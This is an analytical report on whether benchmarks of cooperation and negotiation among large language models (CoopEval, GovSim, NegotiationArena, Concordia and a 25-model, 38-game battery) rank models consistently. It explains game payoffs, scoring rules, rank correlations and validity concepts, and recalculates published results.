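# Do different cooperation and negotiation benchmarks rank AI models the same way?

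## What would it mean for two cooperation benchmarks to agree?

Cooperation benchmarks are standardized tests of how far an AI model acts for the joint benefit of a group when it could gain more by acting selfishly. Most have large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play games that economists designed for experiments on people. The model reads the rules as text, replies with a move, and earns points that depend on both its own move and those of the other players. A suite is a published set of such games or simulations with fixed rules and scoring, and a battery is a suite in which the same models play many different games under one set-up.

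In an early study, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested GPT-3 and another model on a few hundred short written scenarios. The tests have since grown. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Showing that a model's scores reflect a cooperative disposition, meaning a stable tendency to cooperate across different situations, requires evidence from more than one suite. A model that scores as cooperative on one test should also do so on others, though this expectation needs to be defined carefully.

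### The games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. In the simplest example, the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), but if both players defect, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3. Mutual cooperation is the social optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff for the group (6 points, against 5 if one player defects and 2 if both do). Other numbers would also work if they kept the same order, from highest to lowest: the temptation to defect, the reward for mutual cooperation, the punishment for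 mutual defection, and the payoff of a lone cooperator. Benchmarks usually score a model by its cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which it takes the action defined as cooperative.

In a repeated game, a player that cares only about its own points can have good reason to cooperate if its partner will remember its moves. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited colleagues to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner among 14 entries was "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move (Milinski 2026, *Economic Games*). A cooperation rate of 80 percent in a repeated game is therefore weaker evidence of goodwill than the same rate in a single round.

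The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member starts with some points and decides how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all members, including those who contributed nothing. If there are four players and the fund is doubled, each point contributed produces 2 points for the group, but the contributor gets back only half a point.

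In the commons game, players cooperate by limiting how much they take from a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake. Whatever they leave grows by a fixed proportion before the next round. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that ends once the players have emptied the stock.

In the trust game, a trustor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. Only the trustor's decision involves a guess about the other player's character.

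In the other two games, players divide a fixed sum. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share to a responder, who can accept it or reject it and leave both with nothing. According to Milinski, students offer about 40 percent and usually reject offers below 30 percent. In the Nash demand game, both players name the share they want at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, each player gets what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. The game is named after the mathematician John Nash, whose *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) modeled negotiation as a game in its own right. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, it has no single move that is the selfish choice against every partner. Any two demands that add up to exactly the whole are stable, since neither player can gain by changing a demand alone.

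### Levels, orders and responses

Two benchmarks can agree on the average level of cooperation, the ranking of the models, or how the models respond when conditions change. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others. Four invented models, with cooperation rates on three invented benchmarks, illustrate the difference between level and ranking.

| Model | Suite X | Suite Y | Suite Z |
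|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Birch | 85% | 25% | 70% |
| Cedar | 70% | 10% | 85% |
| Dogwood | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Average | 75% | 20% | 75% |

X and Y rank the four models in the same order and Z reverses it, even though the average scores on X and Z are similar and the average on Y is different. Someone choosing a model for a cooperative task would therefore pick the same one using X or Y, but the top model on Z is the one that X and Y rank last.

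Absolute scores are a poor guide to whether two benchmarks agree, because they depend so heavily on the rules of the games. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same six models on four social dilemmas, first without and then with arrangements meant to make cooperation worthwhile. It scored earnings rather than cooperation rates, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 0.07 with no arrangement, 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 0.80 with contracts, under which players could agree to pay one another for particular moves. If one team had published only the games with no arrangement and another only the games with contracts, their readers would have very different ideas of how cooperative language models are.

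Benchmarks can agree about how each model responds to a change in the game and still rank the models differently. Suppose that repeating a game raises the cooperation rate of one invented model, Elm, from 20 to 80 percent, but raises that of another, Fir, only from 50 to 55 percent, and that every suite that tests repetition shows these same effects. Each model behaves consistently, yet a suite of single-round games puts Fir ahead and a suite of repeated games puts Elm ahead.

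The usual measure of agreement in order is a rank correlation, a number from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The commonest version is Spearman's rho. One ranks the models on each suite, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For n models,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

For suites X and Y every difference is zero, so rho is 1. For X and Z the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, ignoring signs because the differences are squared. The squares add up to 20, so rho is 1 − 120/60 = −1. If two suites differed only in swapping Ash and Birch, the squares would add up to 2 and rho would be 0.8. Although 0.8 is high, chance alone will often produce it with so few models. Kendall's tau, a common alternative, is the share of model pairs that the two suites order the same way minus the share they order differently.

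The short formula assumes that no two models tie. When models do tie, researchers give each the average of the ranks they occupy, then compute an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Cooperation tests can produce many ties or near-ties. In the bare dilemmas of *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues found that every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost always. When nearly all models have cooperation rates near zero, the benchmark barely ranks them, so a low rho with another benchmark is weak evidence about whether the models differ in disposition.

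### From agreement to a shared trait

If two suites produce a high rho, some common factor is ordering the models in both, but that factor need not be cooperativeness. Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests, and *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a way to deal with it that is still used.

Campbell and Fiske observed that every test score mixes the trait being measured with the method used to measure it, such as the question format, the rater, or the apparatus. A test therefore needs both convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity is the degree to which different tests meant to measure the same trait agree. Discriminant validity is the degree to which a test does not merely measure some other trait, and a test can fail here by correlating too well with something it was supposed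 to differ from. Both are distinct from reliability, which is how closely a test's scores repeat when the same test is run again on the same subjects. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. By that standard, agreement between two wordings of the same prisoner's dilemma is close to the reliability end, while agreement between a prisoner's dilemma and a fishing simulation from separate research teams is much closer to the validity end.

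The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations among several traits, each measured by several methods. Applying it to language models would require at least one trait besides cooperation, and general ability is the obvious candidate. The table below shows the pattern we would expect if a general cooperative disposition existed. The last column gives the corresponding correlations from an example Campbell and Fiske invented to illustrate the method.

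| Two sets of scores for the same models | What they share | Expected agreement | Value in the 1959 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suite of dilemmas, run twice | Trait and method | Highest (reliability) | 0.89 |
| Cooperation in the dilemmas; cooperation in a fishing simulation | Trait only | High (convergent validity) | 0.57 |
| Cooperation in the dilemmas; reasoning puzzles in the same format | Method only | Lower than the row above | 0.51 |
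| Cooperation in the dilemmas; a separate mathematics test | Neither | Lowest | 0.22 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most demanding because it requires cooperation in one setting to predict cooperation in a quite different setting better than it predicts an unrelated skill tested in the same way. Human tests often failed this requirement. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske reviewed a series of such matrices, which they had not set out to fill with bad examples, and concluded that the method of measurement usually accounted for more of the differences between people than the trait did. Low agreement between cooperation suites would therefore resemble what was often found in human testing.

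### Rival explanations

If there is one general disposition, the pattern in the table should appear across dilemmas, shared resources and perhaps bargaining, apart from some noise.

Models might instead have several separate dispositions. Thielmann and colleagues argue that games differ in what they allow a player to express. A game may let a player exploit others without penalty, let a player repay earlier behavior, set short-term against long-term interests, or make a player depend on others whose choices are still unknown. In people, each feature engages a different psychological process, from unconditional concern for others to beliefs about how kind others are. On this analysis, the one-shot prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game have the same two features, exploitation and dependence. A responder in the ultimatum game faces neither and instead reacts to an offer already made.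 If the scheme also applies to language models, which is an assumption, suites should agree within families of games that share features and disagree between families.

A third possibility is that the scores measure general ability rather than cooperativeness. A classic example in humans is a test of "social intelligence" that Robert Thorndike examined in 1936. In the part of the data that Campbell and Fiske reproduce, three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at least as strongly (0.29 to 0.40) with subtests of mental alertness that used a different kind of task, so there was no sign of a separate social trait. The same problem could affect language model benchmarks. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximize its own points, and they present their scores as a signal of reasoning about cooperation. A capable and selfish model will cooperate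 where contracts or repetition make cooperation earn it more points, and will defect in a single round. Ability would then lead suites that reward cooperation to rank models similarly and one-shot dilemmas to rank them in the reverse order, so a strongly negative rho would be as informative as a positive one.

A model's behavior might also be specific to each game. Early researchers saw laboratory animals' behavior vary with the test apparatus so often that they spoke of "apparatus factors". In one experiment from 1937, measurements depended more on the apparatus than on the drive being measured. Hunger and thirst on an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated measurements of either drive, while hunger on the wheel and hunger in an obstruction box correlated at 0.48. A language model could similarly have its own habits for each game, especially for games it has read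 about. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in the training text. If models do have such habits, each game would give repeatable scores that predict little about any other game.

These explanations can each be partly true, and it is hard to separate them using a single battery of tests. For tests of people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, which used both verbal and pictorial questions, the psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that one general factor accounted for 61 percent of the systematic variation in scores. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that this factor could come from the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all the tests shared, just as well as from a broad trait. The games in a battery of language-model tests also tend to share features, from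 the prompt template to the scoring code, so a "general factor" of cooperation found within one battery could come from those features too. Comparing suites that different teams built independently is a harder test of whether the factor reflects a broad trait, provided the teams define cooperation the same way.

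## What do the different benchmarks count as cooperation?

A benchmark's designers have to turn the record of moves and payoffs into a score for each model. They can count cooperative moves, measure how close the group came to its best outcome, check whether a shared resource survived, or add up each model's payoffs. Each scoring rule favors a different style of play, so two teams could run identical games with identical models and publish different rankings. A reader can often predict the difference from the scoring rules alone.

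### Moves and amounts

The cooperation rate depends only on whether each move is labeled cooperative, not on what the partner did or what anyone earned. Labeling is easy in the prisoner's dilemma, which has two moves, but harder in games with more. In the traveler's dilemma, one of the four games in *CoopEval*, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that many points. If they differ, both earn the lower number, plus 2 points for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 5 is the most cooperative move and naming 2 the least, but someone has to decide whether a 4 counts as cooperation.

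In games where players choose how much to give or take, designers can use that amount as the score. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 models on six group games and recorded the average amount that players contributed, extracted or withdrew. It also measured each model's distance from the social optimum, on a scale where 0 is the optimum and 1 is the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by being the only one to change their move. In a simple public goods game, amount and distance rank models the same way, because every extra token contributed makes the group better off.

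The two scores diverge in the collective-risk game, where the group has a target. Ten players each receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to contribute. If the contributions total at least 100 by the end, everyone keeps what they saved. If they fall short, there is a 50 percent chance that everyone loses all their savings. Contributions beyond 100 have no effect. Kumar and colleagues give the fair share as about 1.25 tokens per player per round, although 100 tokens spread over ten players and ten rounds is exactly 1. The table uses 1 and assumes that all ten players contribute the same amount. Its figures are calculated from the rules, not taken from experiments.

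| Tokens each player gives per round | Group total | Expected savings per player | Distance from the fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 80 | 1 |
| 9 | 900 | 10 | 8 |

Some small models, such as Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B, gave between 8.7 and 9.8 tokens a round. They rank near the top by amount given but near the bottom by closeness to the optimum. In absolute terms, they are farther from the optimum than a model that gives nothing. Ten players who gave this much would keep 2 to 13 tokens each over the whole game, while ten free-riders could expect to keep 50 each.

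These models were probably not being generous. In a commons game, the same small models took 9.5 to 10 of the 10 tokens allowed. They also chose 9.9 to 10 out of 10 in a game about effort, where choosing the maximum is best for everyone. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models fall back on extreme choices whatever the game. A habit of picking large numbers would look generous in one game, greedy in another and well coordinated in a third. Larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B gave 1.0 to 2.1 tokens in the collective-risk game, which looks stingy when scored by amount and nearly ideal when scored by distance.

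Designers must also choose which contributions to count. In the same study's public goods game, players can keep their tokens, put them in their own team's pool, or put them in a pool both teams share. The main score counts only contributions to the team pool, so a model that gave everything to the shared pool would score zero, the same as one that kept everything.

### Survival and yield

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that scores what happens to a shared resource. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A full run lasts 12 months. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and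 a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

Piatti and colleagues argue that no single number can describe such a game, so they report six.

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Survival time | Months for which the stock stays above 5 tons |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last all 12 months |
| Total gain | One agent's catch over the whole run |
| Efficiency | The group's total catch as a share of the best sustainable total |
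| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, of the agents' total catches |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable threshold |

The sustainable threshold is the largest catch that leaves enough fish for the stock to recover by the next month. With a full lake it is 50 tons, so the best sustainable total over 12 months is 600 tons and

efficiency = 1 − max(0, 600 − total catch) / 600.

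Survival and efficiency can rank two groups in opposite orders. Suppose that five cautious agents each catch 1 ton a month. Their lake stays full and they survive every run, but they catch only 60 tons, for an efficiency of 10 percent. Five greedy agents who empty the lake in the first month do far worse on survival, but they catch 100 tons, for an efficiency of 16.7 percent. The published results show a smaller reversal. Claude 3 Opus has a higher survival rate than GPT-4-turbo (46.7 against 40.0 percent) but a lower efficiency (48.8 against 52.0), though both gaps are small compared with the margins of error.

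Over-usage is a poor measure on its own because it counts how often agents exceed the threshold, not by how much. Llama-3-8B never sustained a resource past the first month, yet its over-usage was 20.0 percent, slightly lower than the 21.0 percent of Claude 3 Opus, one of the most successful models.

Even metrics with the same name can differ. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) follows GovSim in reporting survival time and efficiency, but its survival time also ends when the first agent starves. Its efficiency is each round's harvest divided by the optimal harvest, averaged over all rounds. A ratio above 1 means that the agents took too much in that round, so a higher number is not always better.

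GovSim scores also describe a group rather than an individual. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five agents in a simulation run on the same language model, a setup called self-play. A model that cooperates well with copies of itself might still do badly with other agents, or exploit them.

### Credit for what other players do

The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested agents with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its five kinds of simulated scenario, which include haggling over fruit, organizing a strike and forming an alliance between villages. The designers classified strategies as cooperative or uncooperative in advance. An agent's score is the share of the agents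 in the scenario that end up playing cooperative strategies together.

An agent therefore earns credit for persuading others to cooperate and gains little by cooperating alone. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the contestant's agent form the majority, so its own behavior largely determines the score. In "visitor" scenarios, it is in the minority and has to recognize what the others are doing and fit in. Some of the final scenarios included uncooperative partners, to test whether agents could adapt when there was little chance to cooperate.

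Scores from such varied scenarios are hard to compare, so the organizers first rescaled each score using the lowest and highest values possible in its scenario. They then ranked the agents with Elo, the chess rating system, in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. Elo ratings can be unstable when contestants are close, so Smith and colleagues repeated the ranking with three methods from voting theory. The same three agents ranked highest every time.

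That agreement supports the choice of winners, but it isn't evidence of which language model is most cooperative, because every contestant had to use the same one, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The contest ranks agent designs, since the teams competed only on the code around the model, such as memory and planning.

### Deals, surplus and winning

In bargaining, "doing well" can mean closing the deal, creating value for both sides, or getting the larger share. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) presents NegotiationArena, a platform that includes a sale in which an object costs the seller 40 to make and is worth 60 to the buyer. A sale at any price between 40 and 60 creates a joint surplus of 20. At a price of 45, the buyer gains 15 and the seller 5; at 55, the gains are reversed. The price within this range doesn't affect the agreement rate or the joint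 surplus, but it determines each negotiator's share.

NegotiationArena has no separate score for cooperation. Its two main metrics are win rate and average payoff. A model wins if it ends up with more resources than its opponent, and the win rate leaves out ties. In its ultimatum game, where players can make counteroffers over several turns, an even split of the $100 is a tie. A model that always agreed on even splits would earn $50 a game and have no win rate.

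Win rate and average payoff also diverge for real models. In a game of trading resources, GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 when moving second, but Claude 2.1 had the higher average payoff (2.45 against 1.38). Bianchi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gave up too much of its plentiful resource to get more of the scarce one. In the ultimatum game, telling GPT-4 to be cunning and insulting raised its win rate to 82 percent but left its average payoff almost unchanged, because some negotiations now ended without a deal, which left both sides with nothing.

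Scores also depend on whether a benchmark counts delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of bargaining in supply chains, agents closed 98.9 percent of deals and achieved 95.4 percent of the possible joint surplus. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for perfectly rational negotiators. When the surplus was discounted for delay, the agents' efficiency fell to 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for the rational negotiators. If most models close nearly every deal, the agreement rate will hardly separate them, and a ranking by discounted surplus will mainly reflect speed.

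### Three ways to score earnings

*CoopEval* ranks models by what they earn, measured in three ways. These are easiest to follow in its one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. Tewolde and colleagues found that the models almost always defect, except for GPT-4o, which cooperates about half the time in this game and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. A simplified example has five models that always defect and a sixth, called Coin, that cooperates exactly half the time.

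The mean payoff is a model's average over all pairings, including one with its own copy. Coin averages 0.5 points against each of the five defectors and 1.5 against its copy, for a mean of 0.67. A defector earns 1 point against each defector and averages 2 against Coin, for a mean of 1.17. The measured means are close to these figures. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 in this game, and the other five models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28.

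A mean over all pairings weights every model equally. Tewolde and colleagues also simulate what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. They use replicator dynamics, a procedure from evolutionary game theory. All models start with equal shares of the population. Each step multiplies a model's share by e^(0.1 × payoff), where payoff is the model's average payoff against the current mix, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. A model's score, which they call fitness, is what it would earn against the population after 1,000 steps.

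Coin earns half a point less than a defector in any mix, so its share shrinks by about 5 percent per step relative to the defectors' share, and it almost disappears. Against the remaining defectors, Coin would earn 0.5 and another defector 1. The measured fitness was 0.47 for GPT-4o and 0.90 to 1.00 for the rest. The defectors' scores also fell, because they had no one left to exploit.

Deviation ratings, which Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed in *Deviation Ratings*, treat the choice of model as a game of its own. Each user picks a model to play on their behalf. Imagine a coordinator who draws a line-up of models at random, with known probabilities, and tells each user which one to use. A user could instead ignore the draw and always use one particular model. The change in that user's expected payoff is the model's deviation gain. The ratings come from a repeated calculation:

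1. Find the probabilities that make the largest deviation gain as small as possible.
2. Give the model or models with that gain their final rating, equal to the gain.
3. Repeat for the remaining models, keeping the ratings already set, until every model has one.

The highest possible rating is zero, and higher ratings are better. In the simplified example, the coordinator draws only defectors. A user who insists on a particular defector gains nothing, so each defector gets 0. A user who insists on Coin loses half a point, so Coin gets −0.5. *CoopEval* then converts the ratings to ranks.

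The main advantage of this method is that adding copies of a model doesn't change the ratings, a property that Marris and colleagues call clone invariance. Mean payoffs don't have this property. If a suite includes several near-identical models that are easy to exploit, the model that exploits them best gets extra credit for each one. This matters for *CoopEval*, whose six entries include the same Gemini model with and without reasoning.

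Without a mechanism to support cooperation, GPT-4o has the highest cooperation rate but ranks last on all three metrics. Its mean payoff over the four dilemmas is −0.132, on the scale where universal defection is 0, while the other models score between 0.085 and 0.143. Its score is negative because cooperating with a defector gives a lower payoff than defecting too.

These two rankings are nearly reversed, but the evidence for a reversal comes from one model, GPT-4o. If the five newer models count as exactly tied at zero cooperation, Spearman's rho between cooperation and mean payoff is about −0.65, calculated from the published scores. Without GPT-4o, all the models would be tied, so there would be no ranking by cooperation. GPT-4o's high cooperation rate also doesn't show that it cares more about its partners. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognized which move was best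 for it but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". On average, half of such random choices count as cooperation.

### Which scores should agree

Some metrics must agree because they are almost the same measurement. In GovSim, efficiency is the average agent's total gain divided by 120, unless the group exceeds the sustainable total, so efficiency and gain should produce the same ranking. The three *CoopEval* metrics must also rank two models the same way if one earns at least as much as the other against every possible opponent. They can disagree when one model does well against weak players and another does well against strong ones. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial population and the second-lowest after replicator dynamics.

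Other pairs of measures should rank models similarly only under certain conditions. A higher cooperation rate brings a group closer to the social optimum when full cooperation is optimal, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but not when it is best to contribute a moderate amount, as in the collective-risk game. Survival and efficiency should rank models similarly if the weaker ones fail by taking too much, and differently if some take too little. In bargaining, the agreement rate and the joint surplus should usually rise together, but a model can raise both by accepting bad terms, which lowers its own payoff and its win rate.

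Whether models rank the same by cooperation and by earnings depends largely on their partners. Coin earns less than any of the five defectors when it plays against them. But when each model plays a copy of itself, Coin averages 1.5 points and a defector 1, so the most cooperative model also earns the most. Self-play earnings in a social dilemma should therefore rank models in the same order as cooperation rates, while earnings in one-shot games against other models should tend to reverse that order.

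## Do models keep their rank from game to game within one battery?

Model rankings are most likely to agree between games in the same battery, because those games share the same models, prompt format and scoring code. If models swap places even here, rankings from independent teams are unlikely to match well. One way to test this is to compute the rank correlation between models' scores on each pair of games. Neither of the papers on the two largest batteries includes these correlations, although both link to public data. Their published figures give partial answers, and two smaller batteries have enough published scores to calculate the correlations directly.

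### Twenty-five models, 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses the larger of the two batteries, with 38 games. Ten measure cooperation: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games with different returns, a commons game, a diner's dilemma and the El Farol bar problem. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order the expensive dish. In the El Farol problem, going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60 percent of the players go. The other 28 games cover coordination, fairness, trust, strategic depth, competition, negotiation and risk. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes that number in advance. The options have neutral labels such as J and F, so a model can't cooperate just by picking the friendlier word.

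Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while coordination rates ranged only from 62 to 85 percent. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth, and about 0.52 for cooperation, the last calculated here from the published rates. The study's headline 48-fold difference in cooperation depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano's near-zero rate. Claude Opus 4.6's rate is 11 times that of the second-lowest model, GPT-5 Mini, at 6.3 percent.

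Models differ widely in their average cooperation, but each published rate pools all ten games and many opponents, so these rates can't be used to tell whether the same models are ahead in each game. In a chart in the supplement, the frontier Claude models have high median rates but vary widely from game to game, while the models that rarely cooperate are near zero in every game. The bottom of the ranking is therefore probably stable across games, but the order higher up is less certain.

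The spread of individual trials supports the same conclusion. The models' average rates have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, and 20 of the 25 models vary by more than that across their own trials. Some of this variation comes from the games and some from the opponents, and the published figures don't separate the two.

### Different models had different opponents

Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The plan was to run each combination of game and opponent five times. The other nine, all frontier models, played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. These nine include the four models with the highest cooperation rates, and the sixteen include the five with the lowest, so the ranking could partly reflect which opponents the models played.

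According to counts in the supplement, partners had cooperated before 52 to 73 percent of the frontier models' moves, compared with 27 to 62 percent for the other models. Most models cooperate far more after cooperation than after defection, so more cooperative partners would raise their scores.

The supplement also reports how often each model cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. The average of the two rates gives a rough correction, an estimate of how often the model would cooperate with partners who cooperate half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates are 92.8 and 4.5 percent, so the adjusted rate is 48.7 percent. The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations.

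| Model | Frontier group | Published cooperation rate (%) | Moves that followed a partner's cooperation (%) | Adjusted rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 71.5 | 72 | 48.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 70.9 | 73 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 70.4 | 73 | 47.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 69.0 | 71 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 56.8 | 62 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 56.2 | 67 | 40.2 |
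| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 53.7 | 68 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | No | 50.3 | 56 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | No | 49.4 | 62 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 48.4 | 66 | 34.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 39.8 | 50 | 36.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | No | 39.3 | 50 | 35.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 38.5 | 52 | 34.3 |
| Ministral 14B | No | 37.5 | 47 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | No | 36.6 | 53 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 35.7 | 52 | 31.6 |
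| DeepSeek V3 | No | 31.0 | 46 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 28.5 | 39 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | No | 26.5 | 42 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | Yes | 23.0 | 53 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 19.9 | 37 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | No | 15.1 | 32 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 8.3 | 27 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 6.3 | 32 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | No | 1.5 | 31 | 1.6 |

The correction hardly changes the order of the models. Spearman's rho between the published and adjusted rates is 0.97, and no model moves more than four places. But the correction narrows the gaps between models considerably. The four frontier Claude models lead the two Haiku models by about 31 points in the published rates and by only 12 in the adjusted rates. With partners who cooperate 70 percent of the time, the lead would be about 16 points.

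This method probably corrects too much. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates because the model did so first, so a model deserves some credit for its partners' cooperation. The method also leaves out the first round, in which the frontier Claude models always cooperated, and it can't correct for differences in which games the models completed. The number of cooperation trials ranges from 56 to 90 among the frontier models and from 262 to 616 among the others, so the mix of games and opponents may differ even within each group.

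### What the principal components measure

The study also used principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few weighted sums, called components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most across models, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If a single trait governed behavior in every game, the first component would account for most of the variation. It accounted for 24.8 percent and the second for 10.1 percent, leaving about 65 percent for all the others.

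The analysis behind these figures didn't use cooperation rates, so the figures are weak evidence against a general cooperative disposition. It used five measures of playing style in each game: how varied the model's choices were, how consistent they were, how it played in the first round, how its play changed in the last round, and how often it made its most common choice. A model that always cooperates and one that always defects would get the same scores on most of these. The study describes the first component as "overall behavioural intensity".

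The size of the first component is also hard to interpret. Some of the measures overlap by definition, which makes the first component larger. For example, a model that nearly always makes the same choice must also have little variety in its choices. Including auctions and guessing games, which have little to do with cooperation, could make the first component smaller. Even random data would produce a first component of roughly 8 percent with 25 models and 190 unrelated measures, the maximum for five measures in each of 38 games. The result of 24.8 percent suggests that some aspects of playing style carry over between games. Testing whether cooperativeness does would require analyzing the models' cooperation rates in each of the ten cooperation games.

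### Cooperation and trust

The paper comes closest to comparing two kinds of prosocial behavior in a table of averages for the seven companies whose models it tested. The table lists the cooperation rate and a trust index from 0 to 1, based on games such as the trust game. The ranks and squared differences below are this report's own calculations.

| Provider | Models | Cooperation (%) | Rank | Trust index | Rank | Squared difference |
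|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 55.2 | 1 | 0.57 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 49.4 | 2 | 0.45 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral | 1 | 37.5 | 3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 33.8 | 4 | 0.41 | 6 | 4 |
| Google | 6 | 32.2 | 5 | 0.44 | 5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 28.3 | 6 | 0.40 | 7 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 19.9 | 7 | 0.59 | 1 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 46, so rho = 1 − 6 × 46 / (7 × 48) = 0.18. Meta accounts for 36 of the 46. If the other six providers are re-ranked without it, the sum is 4 and rho is 0.89. Meta's only entry, Llama 3.3 70B, is last in cooperation and first in trust, so whether the two rankings look almost unrelated or closely matched depends on one model. Llama was unusual in that it cooperated more often after a partner defected than after a partner cooperated. That isn't a good reason to exclude it, because a general disposition should hold for unusual models too.

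Provider averages are also a crude substitute for results from individual models. OpenAI's average covers eight models with cooperation rates from 1.5 to 53.7 percent, while three providers have only one model each. About 60 percent of the variation in cooperation between models is within providers, again calculated from the published rates. The printed averages also don't quite match those rates. For example, Anthropic's printed average is 55.2 percent, but its six models average 60.2. If simple averages of the models' rates replace the printed ones, Google and DeepSeek swap places in cooperation, and rho becomes 0.21 with Meta and 0.94 without it.

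The paper gives trust scores for only a few individual models, but the highest and lowest are consistent with a single disposition behind trust and cooperation. GPT-5 Nano has both the lowest trust index (0.03) and the lowest cooperation rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest trust index (0.66) and the third-highest cooperation rate. However, the study found no tendency for cooperative models to demand less in bargaining.

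### Forty-one models, six games

Kumar and colleagues tested more models on fewer games. Ten players, in two groups of five, made numerical choices, usually for three rounds. The team ran 50 simulations per model in each set-up. The games differ in how much a selfish player gives up by cooperating.

In the weakest-link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort among all ten players, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10, and a player who lowers their effort earns less, so cooperation requires confidence in the others but no sacrifice.

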